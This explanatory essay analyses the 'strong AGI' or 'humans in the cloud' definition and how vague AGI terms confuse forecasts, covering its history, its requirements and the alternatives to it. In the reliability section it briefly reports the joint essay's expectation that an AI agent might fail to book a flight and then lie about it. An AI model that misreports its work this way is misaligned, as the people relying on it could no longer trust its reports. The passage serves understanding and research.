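# "Strong AGI" as "humans in the cloud": what the definition says, and how unclear AGI terms confuse forecasts

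## Where the definition comes from, and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. People disagree about how high the level must be and how wide the range. Stanford HAI, a university institute, calls the term controversial partly for this reason in *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* and adds that no single test is universally accepted. "Strong AGI" is a demanding version of AGI. In November 2025 six researchers, most of them on opposite sides of an argument about AI's future, used it to mean something like "humans in the cloud": AI systems at least as capable as top people. An employer could presumably hire these systems over a network, the way companies now rent computing power.

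They had a practical reason to spell this out, since forecasts of AGI used different definitions or none. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. According to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The *State of AI Report* of October 2026, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, closed its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 prediction?"), Lee (2026) pointed out that this prediction didn't define AGI. Lee compared it with a forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys. The panel's middle estimate was 2050 for AI that beats the top 10 per cent of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

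Those dates can't be compared as forecasts of one event, because only LEAP's version includes a price and it is unclear what event the 2027 date refers to.

Two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may be predicting different things. One may mean what OpenAI's 2018 charter describes, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The other may mean a world economy growing at 10 per cent a year. *AGI*, a short briefing from the AI evaluation group METR, includes this among the economic definitions in circulation. The first prediction could come true years before the second, or without it.

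People who agree on the facts can also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas therefore puts AGI in the past and Bach puts it in the future, yet both could accept that the models have an open-ended range and that they consumed most of the internet. They may well disagree about other things, but they differ here mostly over what "AGI" means.

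### What a forecast is made of

In forecasting, a *milestone* is a stated condition that is first met on a particular date. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has defined some unusually explicit ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would keep it over its human software engineers. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on a "Superhuman AI Researcher". That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human team in the world with no AI. Both conditions are awkward to check because no company is likely to face exactly these choices. Still, readers know what each date refers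 to and can see that an AI might meet the coding condition well before the research one.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. A full one gives a probability for every date. Most people quote only the *median*, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50 per cent chance of having happened, which is easily confused with the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 in 2027, 14 in 2028, 10 in 2029 and 7 in 2030, and spreads the remaining 46 thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the total probability is only 23 per cent by the end of that year and 47 per cent by the end of 2029. It passes 50 per cent during 2030, so the median is 2030. Someone could honestly summarise this forecast as either "AGI in 2027" or "AGI in 2030".

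Something very like this happened to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), whose *AI 2027* told the story of superhuman AI arriving in the year of its title. Many readers took 2027 for the group's central estimate. In November 2025 the group added a note: 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and their medians were somewhat later. (When a whole panel reports a median, as LEAP did, the figure is usually the middle answer among its members, which is a different quantity again.)

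Arguments about what AI can already do often use two more terms, *benchmark* and *AI agent*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which the six researchers describe in a footnote as "exams, but for AI systems instead of students". An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, checking the result of each before choosing the next, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and stops. Booking a flight on an airline's ordinary website, for example, is a task for an agent.

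There are also benchmarks for agents, such as ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent in unfamiliar environments with no instructions in words, so that it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A benchmark score therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself, and anyone who uses a score as a milestone has to specify the software.

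### The joint essay of November 2025

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a rival account by Narayanan and Kapoor, followed twelve days later. Both found far more readers than their writers had expected, and the two groups became the standard representatives of their views.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*, think AI will radically transform the world within about a decade and may reach superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans) in that time. They expect progress to be continuous but to speed up sharply once AI systems automate AI research.

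Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a class in which they include technologies with huge effects, such as electricity and the internet. They expect gradual change because getting people and organisations to adopt a technology is the slow part. They use "normal" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

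The two sides argued directly. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side set out to rebut six of the other side's theses. One, in the project's wording, was that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". This oddly combines an objection to the word with a claim about what can exist. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor devoted a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

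By then the joint essay was already under way. In July the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had hosted a workshop that Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. It was probably the July workshop on automating AI research that Newman, Khan and colleagues describe in the CSET report *When AI Builds AI*. Over two days the participants looked for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the group together and wrote a first draft from conversations at CSET, at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere. The other five rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published the essay on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

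The first of the essay's eleven points of agreement is that AI will be a normal technology *before strong AGI*. The second is that strong AGI, if it came in the near future, would not be a normal technology. Both points depend on what "strong AGI" means, and the six writers noted that people's different uses of the term had caused "substantial confusion". They therefore defined it, in a parenthesis, as "something like 'humans in the cloud'", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, operate autonomously and coordinate with each other "at least as well ...". They added that such systems can in general do "virtually everything humans can do just as well but faster and cheaper".

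That is the whole definition, and it is informal ("something like", "virtually", "in general"). Its writers meant it only for that essay, and even there they did not quite keep to it. Under their fifth point, on whether AI will matter as much as the internet, they use "Strong AGI" loosely for AI more important than any earlier technology, and remark that other people call this superintelligence "or just AGI". The two meanings differ, because an AI could match top humans at everything without being the most important technology in history, at least for a while, if it were scarce or if few people were allowed to use it. From here on, "strong AGI" always has the first meaning, the one in the essay's parenthesis.

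The two camps have not converged since. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) held that the normal-technology framework remains correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. Narayanan also argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

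### "Strong AI" and "AGI" as older terms

Readers who know "strong AI" from philosophy can easily misread "strong AGI". In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished two views of computers. On the "weak" or "cautious" view, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind and testing hypotheses. On the "strong" view, a computer with the right program *is* a mind that literally understands things, and its program also explains how people understand them.

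Searle coined the phrase to attack the idea, using a thought experiment called the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shape and tell him which ones to hand back in response to others. He doesn't know that the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about the story, and the symbols he returns as answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running a program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do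 all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Whether or not that works, Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so no improvement in them could bear on his question. The 2025 definition sets a standard for performance and leaves out understanding, experience and consciousness. A "human in the cloud" could therefore exist even if Searle is right that programs understand nothing.

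Strong AI in Searle's sense could also be true of a program that is not strong AGI. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about restaurant stories, such as whether a man who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Supporters of strong AI, as Searle described them, held that a machine like this literally understood the story. If they were right, strong AI in his sense was true of software that could not have done any job.

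Later writers used the phrase "strong AI" with a different meaning. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly human-level machines and contrasted it with "narrow AI", meaning systems that do one kind of task. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) discusses machines that cross "the threshold of AGI" without suggesting that strong AI and AGI might be different things.

"AGI" has a different origin, in military forecasting. Its first known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who was worried about arms races and wanted a term for AI that could take people's place in them. He defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and is usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human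 intelligence. Such systems, he added, "do not have to be 'conscious'". His criterion was whether they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle. He also anticipated most of the "humans in the cloud" definition by 28 years, pointing out that such machines could be copied without a twenty-year education for each copy, in numbers limited only by manufacturing, and that armies of copies could be networked to work on large problems.

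Hardly anyone adopted the term, and a second group arrived at it independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends asking for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book came out in the mid-2000s. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that he did not love the phrase, and conceded that no real intelligence is completely general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

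He had, however, considered "strong AI" and turned it down. One objection was that its opposite, "weak AI", is rude to systems like the chess computer Deep Blue. The other was that philosophers already used the phrase for something else. (Goertzel described that something else as Searle's hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Searle would have been surprised to find himself its supporter.)

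"Strong AGI" therefore restores the adjective that Goertzel had deliberately avoided. The meaning of "AGI" had loosened so much that, as Musser writes, AI met some of the older definitions several years ago, and adding "strong" is a natural way to specify the top of the range. But the old meaning of "strong" persists. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superintelligence or something like a machine having a soul or being conscious.

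That confusion makes forecasts misleading. Someone convinced by the Chinese room argument can consistently say that strong AI will never exist and that humans in the cloud will be here by 2030. If asked when "strong AGI" will arrive, without being given the definition, that person may well answer "never", which can be mistaken for extreme scepticism about AI progress. Someone else may believe that today's chatbots are conscious and still think they are decades from matching a top engineer. The definition asks for learning "at least as well as top humans", and we can compare how well two systems learn by what each can do afterwards, without first settling whether either understands anything. This answers a philosopher who might object that "learn" and "adapt" describe what minds do, and so make the definition depend on claims about the mind.

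## What each part of "humans in the cloud" requires

The first of the definition's two sentences compares AI with people on five abilities (learning, adapting, generalising, operating autonomously and coordinating), and the second compares them on tasks. Together, they require AI to do work at least as good as that of top humans, at lower cost and in less time, for all but a small share of the types of task people do. Those types include tasks a worker has to learn on the job.

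Let *T* be the list of task types. A task type *t* passes if *quality*(AI, *t*) ≥ *quality*(top humans, *t*), *cost*(AI, *t*) < *cost*(top humans, *t*) and *time*(AI, *t*) < *time*(top humans, *t*). Strong AGI exists once at least a fraction 1 − ε of the task types in *T* pass. The six writers did not give a value for ε, list the task types in *T* or say who the top humans are. They also did not say whether a task that occupies millions of people should count for more than one that occupies a dozen.

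Kokotajlo and Lifland have filled some of these gaps elsewhere. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They seem to treat this as roughly the same as strong AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their November 2025 medians for AGI as 2030 and 2035, the same years they gave for strong AGI in the joint essay. A footnote to the model gives a test for TED-AI. If the system were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it must be able to automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10 per cent of them using half the country's AI computing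 power.

The 95 per cent threshold is a choice, and in 2023 Kokotajlo gave a median for automating 99 per cent of fully remote jobs instead. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the TED-AI definition was useless without a meaning for "virtually", and compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light, where 99 per cent is much harder than 98. The definition still has some use, because a system that can do only half of all remote jobs falls short of any plausible threshold. But the last few per cent could well take years. In a footnote to the Asterisk essay, the *AI 2027* side allows for a long transition between matching top humans at "many/most jobs" and matching them at "~all jobs".

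### Learning, adapting and generalising

To meet the learning requirement, a system has to start a job it doesn't know, improve about as fast as a very able new colleague would, and still retain what it learned a month later. A system that starts every morning from the same state fails, however good that state is. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most of the claimed limits of current methods, but in the AI Futures Project's post he finds two especially plausible, one on learning continually while in use and the other on learning from little data.

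It is unclear how to count practice. Suppose a top travel agent masters a new booking system after ten trips, while an AI needs ten thousand but completes them overnight in a simulator. The AI learns faster if we measure time, but a thousand times more slowly if we count examples. This difference hardly matters where practice is plentiful, but it matters a great deal for surgery or hostage negotiation.

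What experienced workers already know raises a similar problem. Ryan Greenblatt's forum post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* has its own version of TED-AI. A commenter pointed out that some engineers in the supply chain for computing hardware know their particular operation in more detail than any AI will by default. An AI might be able to take over such a job after a month of the engineer's help, but not before. Greenblatt replied that he now sets aside experience that is very specific to one job. The first sentence of the 2025 definition fits that reply, since a top human from outside would need the month too. The second sentence fits it less well, because the engineer is the person who can do the job today.

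Adapting and generalising overlap, and the essay doesn't define either. One way to distinguish them is to say that a system adapts when it copes with changes to its own job (a new form, a new law, a colleague who leaves) and generalises when it handles a situation unlike any it has met. An easy test is to change details that a person would barely notice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) vary the format of a date, for example, or ask an agent to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A system that fails this test doesn't meet the definition, but passing is only weak evidence that it does, because top humans cope with much bigger changes, such as moving to a new field.

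The six writers draw an economic conclusion from this part of the definition. When machines take over a task, the people who did it can usually move to one that machines can't yet do. Strong AGI would be better than people at making that move, so it could take the new tasks as well.

### Working alone, and reliably

To operate autonomously, a system has to carry a job through for as long as a top person would. Before strong AGI, the six writers expect AI to be mostly a tool that can't work by itself for long. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes "full" AGI as doing everything the most capable people do, without needing help or oversight. This is a little stricter than the 2025 definition, since top people ask questions and report to someone. A system fails the 2025 definition if a person has to check each stage before the next can begin, but not merely because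 its owner prefers to supervise it.

Although the parenthesis doesn't mention reliability, the essay's next point treats it as part of the definition: strong AGI will "by definition match or exceed top humans at reliability". This is demanding, because an agent can get most steps right and still fail most ordinary jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors that it never repairs, has a 0.95²⁰ chance, or about 36 per cent, of finishing a 20-step job in which every step has to go right. For a 40-step job, the chance is about 13 per cent. To finish the 20-step job 95 per cent of the time, the agent could make only one mistake in about 390 steps.

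People also make mistakes at individual steps, and they get through long jobs partly because they notice and correct their errors. If the same agent caught and fixed half its errors, it would finish about 60 per cent of the 20-step jobs, rising to about 90 per cent if it caught and fixed nine in ten.

Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly, and researchers disagree about which way they depart from it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results on software and research tasks roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. On that model, an agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a one-in-four chance of completing two days' work. The people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time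 on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of the time at 12 hours, where a constant rate would imply about 6 per cent. They may have been better at recovering from mistakes, or the data may have mixed people of different skill.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length can't establish this. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and agents tend to fail the hard ones early. The long tasks they complete are therefore mostly easy ones, and the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five frontier models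 in an older METR data set, these runs are evidence against a falling rate, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third. If that is typical, 0.95²⁰ is too high an estimate of an agent's chance of completing 20 steps.

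This matters for the definition because top humans are often reliable at a level that nobody has measured in AI. According to Ord, two standard curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 99 per cent of the time differ by a factor of 20.

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same jobs each time, which an employer needs to know. Suppose two agents both succeed 80 per cent of the time across ten jobs. The first always does the same eight and always fails the other two, while the second has an 80 per cent chance at each. An employer can give the first agent its eight jobs and hire a person for the rest, but has to check everything the second does. Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, measure this kind of consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success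 rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36.

An AI's failures may also be worse than a person's. In the Asterisk essay's example, a travel agent asked to book a flight to Paris may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't book a flight to London by accident. The six writers thought that even in 2029 an AI might get distracted by the website, fail to book anything and then lie about it.

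Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how much reliability is enough, even for the narrower Automated Coder. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland explained that their model requires an estimate of how long a coding task (in human working time) such an AI could complete with 80 per cent success. Kokotajlo's median estimate was one year and Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributed the gap mostly to differences in how reliable they think the system must be and how they count time when many people work in parallel. Replacing Kokotajlo's number with Lifland's moved the model's date by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029.

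### Coordinating, and whether a collection can qualify

Strong AGI systems must also coordinate "with each other". They have to divide up work, pass on what they find and combine the results. A system would fail if a single copy worked well but a hundred copies overwrote each other's files. The definition doesn't explicitly include coordinating with people, which most jobs also require, although "virtually everything humans can do" presumably covers it. It also doesn't specify the size of the team. Top humans can coordinate a dozen colleagues or a company of a hundred thousand, which take very different skills.

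Copies have an advantage over human colleagues here. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that similar AI systems can share what they learn directly, including the adjustments that training makes to their internal settings. It also cautions that watching a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always teach you how to make your own.

Identical copies may also share their blind spots. Three independent reviewers who each miss 30 per cent of errors will together miss fewer than 3 per cent, but three copies that all miss the same errors will still miss 30 per cent.

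The definition refers to "AI systems" in the plural and doesn't say whether one model must do everything or a collection of specialists would count. Elsewhere in the essay, when the six writers predict that AI could beat experts on benchmarks, they specify that a single system could do it without separate tuning for each task. They add no such condition to strong AGI, so a collection should count if it passes as a whole. Passing as a whole is harder than it sounds, because people keep inventing new jobs, and some part of the collection has to learn the ones that none of its specialists can do.

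Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem for superintelligence by setting the threshold above what large groups of human experts can do, so it hardly matters whether the AI is one system or millions. It still matters for strong AGI, which has a lower threshold.

### Which humans are "top humans"?

"Top humans" could mean one excellent all-round person or the best people in each field. Suppose an outstanding generalist would score 80 out of 100 in law, chemistry and programming, while the leading specialist in each field would score 95 in that field and much lower in the other two. An AI that scores 85 in all three is strong AGI if the generalist sets the standard, but not if the specialists do.

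No human meets the stricter standard. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that this is also true of its own "full" AGI, and asks readers to imagine the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know of combined into one person. Genewein and colleagues, who use "AGI" for roughly the level of the median human, think expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

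The wording of the 2025 definition supports both readings. "Learn" and "adapt" are general abilities, which suggests comparing the AI with one very able person. The mention of tasks suggests comparing it with the best people in each field, just as an employer who needs a tax lawyer compares candidates with other tax lawyers. The condition at the start of this section follows this second, stricter reading, because it compares the AI with top humans separately for each task.

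A forecast that compares AI with humans needs to name the group of humans, such as the top tenth of practising tax lawyers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that if "human" is unspecified, people who want to announce success can quietly choose a group that AI already beats. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ enormously in schooling, culture and access to tools, and concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison which can't support a theoretical definition. That may be right, but a forecast doesn't need a theoretical definition. Someone also has to measure how well the group's members do, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests of AI lack robust comparisons with people.

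The comparison also depends on which tools the human experts may use. If top programmers may use the latest AI, they can give it the whole job, and the test then compares the AI with itself. Greenblatt therefore limits the experts to AI systems that were public by January 2023, but the joint essay has no such limit.

### Everything, faster and cheaper

The six writers probably meant only work that can be done remotely. The phrase "humans in the cloud" suggests a remote worker, and none of the five abilities needs a body. TED-AI covers only cognitive tasks, and Keep the Future Human similarly limits its claim to jobs that people do mostly by computer or over the phone. But the six wrote "virtually everything humans can do" without adding the word "cognitive". Taken literally, that includes nursing and plumbing, so it is also reasonable to count physical work.

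"Faster and cheaper" sets no minimum, so an AI that saves even a little time and money would qualify. Some tasks can't go much faster whoever does them, such as a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years, so it seems fair to compare only the time spent working. "In general" might mean on nearly every task, or only on average.

Cost is harder to specify than speed. Greenblatt originally required AI that beats top experts to be half their price, but later allowed it to cost up to five times as much. He reasoned that once AI could do everything better, wages would fall and computing would become more expensive until employers hardly cared which they used. AI could therefore fail a test based on market prices because it had become so capable. To avoid this, Greenblatt suggests using the wages and computing prices expected from earlier trends.

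### Why the cloud matters

Gubrud noted in 1997 that people could copy such machines without educating each one. Genewein and colleagues add that people can also run a digital system faster on better hardware, pause it, and start more copies when they need them. A copy includes the memory as well as the program, so if an AI spends a year learning a job, every copy made afterwards has that year's experience.

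An AI that matches one person therefore implies a large workforce. For example, if a data centre ran 10,000 copies around the clock, each working five times as fast as a person, it would do as much work as 210,000 people on a 40-hour week.

The size of that workforce depends on the supply of computers, which the definition doesn't mention. Tom Davidson's work for Open Philanthropy on the speed of AI's advance separates two requirements for automating a share of all tasks: AI must be good enough to do them, and there must be enough computing power to replace everyone who does them now. The word "cheaper" in the definition partly covers the second requirement, because an AI that needed a whole data centre to replace one accountant would cost too much to qualify. If a copy costs less than a worker, anyone who can afford the worker can afford the copy, at least until computers run short.

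In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines literal humans in the cloud, which he calls "ems", short for whole-brain emulations. To make an em, someone scans a particular person's brain in enough detail to build a computer model that responds as the brain would, then runs the model on ordinary hardware. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a small number of unusually productive people.

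Even a literal human in the cloud might not be strong AGI. A brain emulation, or em, of an average clerk clearly isn't. An em of a great physicist might meet the standard if it is set by one excellent person, but not if it is set by the best people in every field. A set of ems of the best people in every field would meet it if they ran cheaply and fast.

The joint essay's "something like" also covers AI that reaches the same performance by a completely different route, and such an AI would have different strengths from an em. An em's abilities are about as uneven as those of the person it came from. AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so by the time it catches up with experts at nearly all its weak points and qualifies as strong AGI, it will probably be well past them at most other tasks. A commenter on Greenblatt's post made a similar argument about Greenblatt's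 version of TED-AI.

### Three imagined systems

A system that gets full marks on every benchmark but forgets everything at the end of each session fails the learning requirement. The six writers allowed for something like this, because they thought AI might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but didn't expect strong AGI before 2029. A system that keeps notes and rereads them every morning is harder to judge. Some people would deny that this is learning, but the system passes if, six months into a job, it does as well as a top human who started on the same day.

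A team of AIs that equals the best people in every field and works faster, but costs ten times as much as a human, fails the cost requirement. It would fail even Greenblatt's looser limit. The result depends on which human the team is compared with. If a leading barrister charges 20 times what an ordinary lawyer does, an AI at ten times the ordinary lawyer's rate is half the price of the person it has to match. The cost may also fall enough soon. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold gap closes in about 20 months. They warn that more advanced AI may need much more computing, which would slow this down. Someone who predicts "no strong AGI before 2030" hasn't ruled out a team this capable but this expensive in 2028.

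Finally, suppose an AI can do every remote job as well as the best people, faster and more cheaply, but nobody has built a useful robot. The AI passes if the list of tasks covers only remote work, but fails if it covers all occupations. No reasonable allowance for "virtually" would change that failure, because far more than one job in 20 must be done in person. Remote work includes some physical tasks, since people already fly drones and operate cranes from a distance. A strong AGI would have to do those as well as the best human operators, with the same machines.

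## How to tell which definition of AGI a forecast uses

Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 without defining it may still have a clear idea of what they mean. Six questions help to find out what it is:

1. Is the target an ability, a set of jobs, an economic effect or an inner process such as understanding?
2. Which people does the forecaster compare the AI with?
3. Does physical work count?
4. Must the system be able to learn new skills, or only have them already?
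5. Do cost and speed matter?
6. Must the system only exist, or must people also be using it widely, or must it have changed society?

The definition of strong AGI describes an ability, compares the system with top humans, and requires it to be able to learn. Cost and speed matter, physical work probably doesn't count, and the definition is met once such a system exists.

An inner process is the hardest of these targets to put a date on. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine earlier definitions, including Searle's strong AI, and recommended dropping conditions about inner processes, partly because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

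### Existing, in use, or changing society

A system can exist for years before it has much effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, therefore distinguishes three stages. *Capability* begins when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* begins when the ability is part of widely used products or ways of working. *Transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a large scale.

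In their example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when AI will reach a level of capability, while the economist is predicting when it will transform the economy.

This works only if a gap of 15 years is believable, and Sarma and colleagues give evidence for and against it. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and very capable AI might help deploy itself.

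Whether AGI could take 15 years to affect employment also depends on what the researcher means by AGI. A system that matches the average professional but costs more and needs checking could easily take that long to show up in employment figures. If the researcher means strong AGI, employers would have to turn down better, faster and cheaper workers for 15 years. Laws or a shortage of computers might cause this, but anyone who accepts both the forecast of strong AGI and the forecast of a 15-year delay should be able to explain the delay.

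The stages also call for different policies. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety measures should depend on what a system can do, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it, but that policies on jobs and education can wait until effects have been measured. In exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

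Some definitions depend on AI's effects rather than its capabilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined *transformative AI* as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later forecasters often used a more measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The term suits a funder who wants to know when AI will matter most, and it avoids arguments about intelligence. A collection of narrow systems that transformed medicine, energy and manufacturing would count even if none of them could hold a conversation. The definition's weakness is that people may recognise the change only long afterwards, so someone in 2040 might not know whether transformative AI had arrived in 2033.

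Money is easier to measure but a poor guide to ability. METR mentions a definition, reportedly from Microsoft and OpenAI, based on $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that by selling a modest assistant to a billion people, or fail to earn it with a brilliant one if competitors drove the price down. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked the idea of a complex real-world task but worried that testing for profit alone could encourage harmful behaviour.

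Writers can easily lose track of what a forecast predicts when they report someone else's. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model forecast the arrival of transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues list transformative AI as a separate definition in one chapter, but in the next they report that Cotra's model put the median for "AGI arrival" at around 2050. They also describe high-level machine intelligence, a milestone in expert surveys, both as machines that outperform humans at every task and as machines that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. News stories can certainly contain the same kind of confusion, since it occurs even in a long report that warns about ambiguous definitions.

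### Work as the measure

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. His "employment test" would instead check whether AI programs could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his suggestion to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

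Nilsson later clarified that nobody had to actually automate the jobs, as long as we could. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), this was partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip manufacturing did. This also weakens the test, because any list of jobs goes out of date.

MIRI suggested choosing a standard list of important jobs and setting an exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. The results would be easy to check, but passing an exam wouldn't prove that a machine could do the job. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a machine that does well on a test designed for people can't necessarily do what a person with the same score can.

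OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous" systems that "outperform humans" at most work that has economic value. The company needed a definition to state its mission and to make an unusual promise. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying the promise therefore requires a forecast, which depends on what "most" means.

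In an economy with 40 lawyers who earn $200,000 a year and 60 cleaners who earn $30,000, an AI might outperform all the lawyers but be unable to clean. It would have mastered 82 per cent of the work by wages, but only 40 per cent by number of workers. The charter also leaves open whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones.

Morris and colleagues add that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They also object that the definition seems to require deployment, because a system has to be in use before it produces value. A forecaster can avoid this requirement by specifying work the AI *could* do.

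METR's own working definition is clearer. The AI must automate the great majority of non-physical work and match experts at it, even on complex projects that last months.

OpenAI's leaders may no longer use the charter's definition. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't define AGI. A reader could reasonably assume the charter's definition, but would be guessing.

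### Which humans, and on how many tasks

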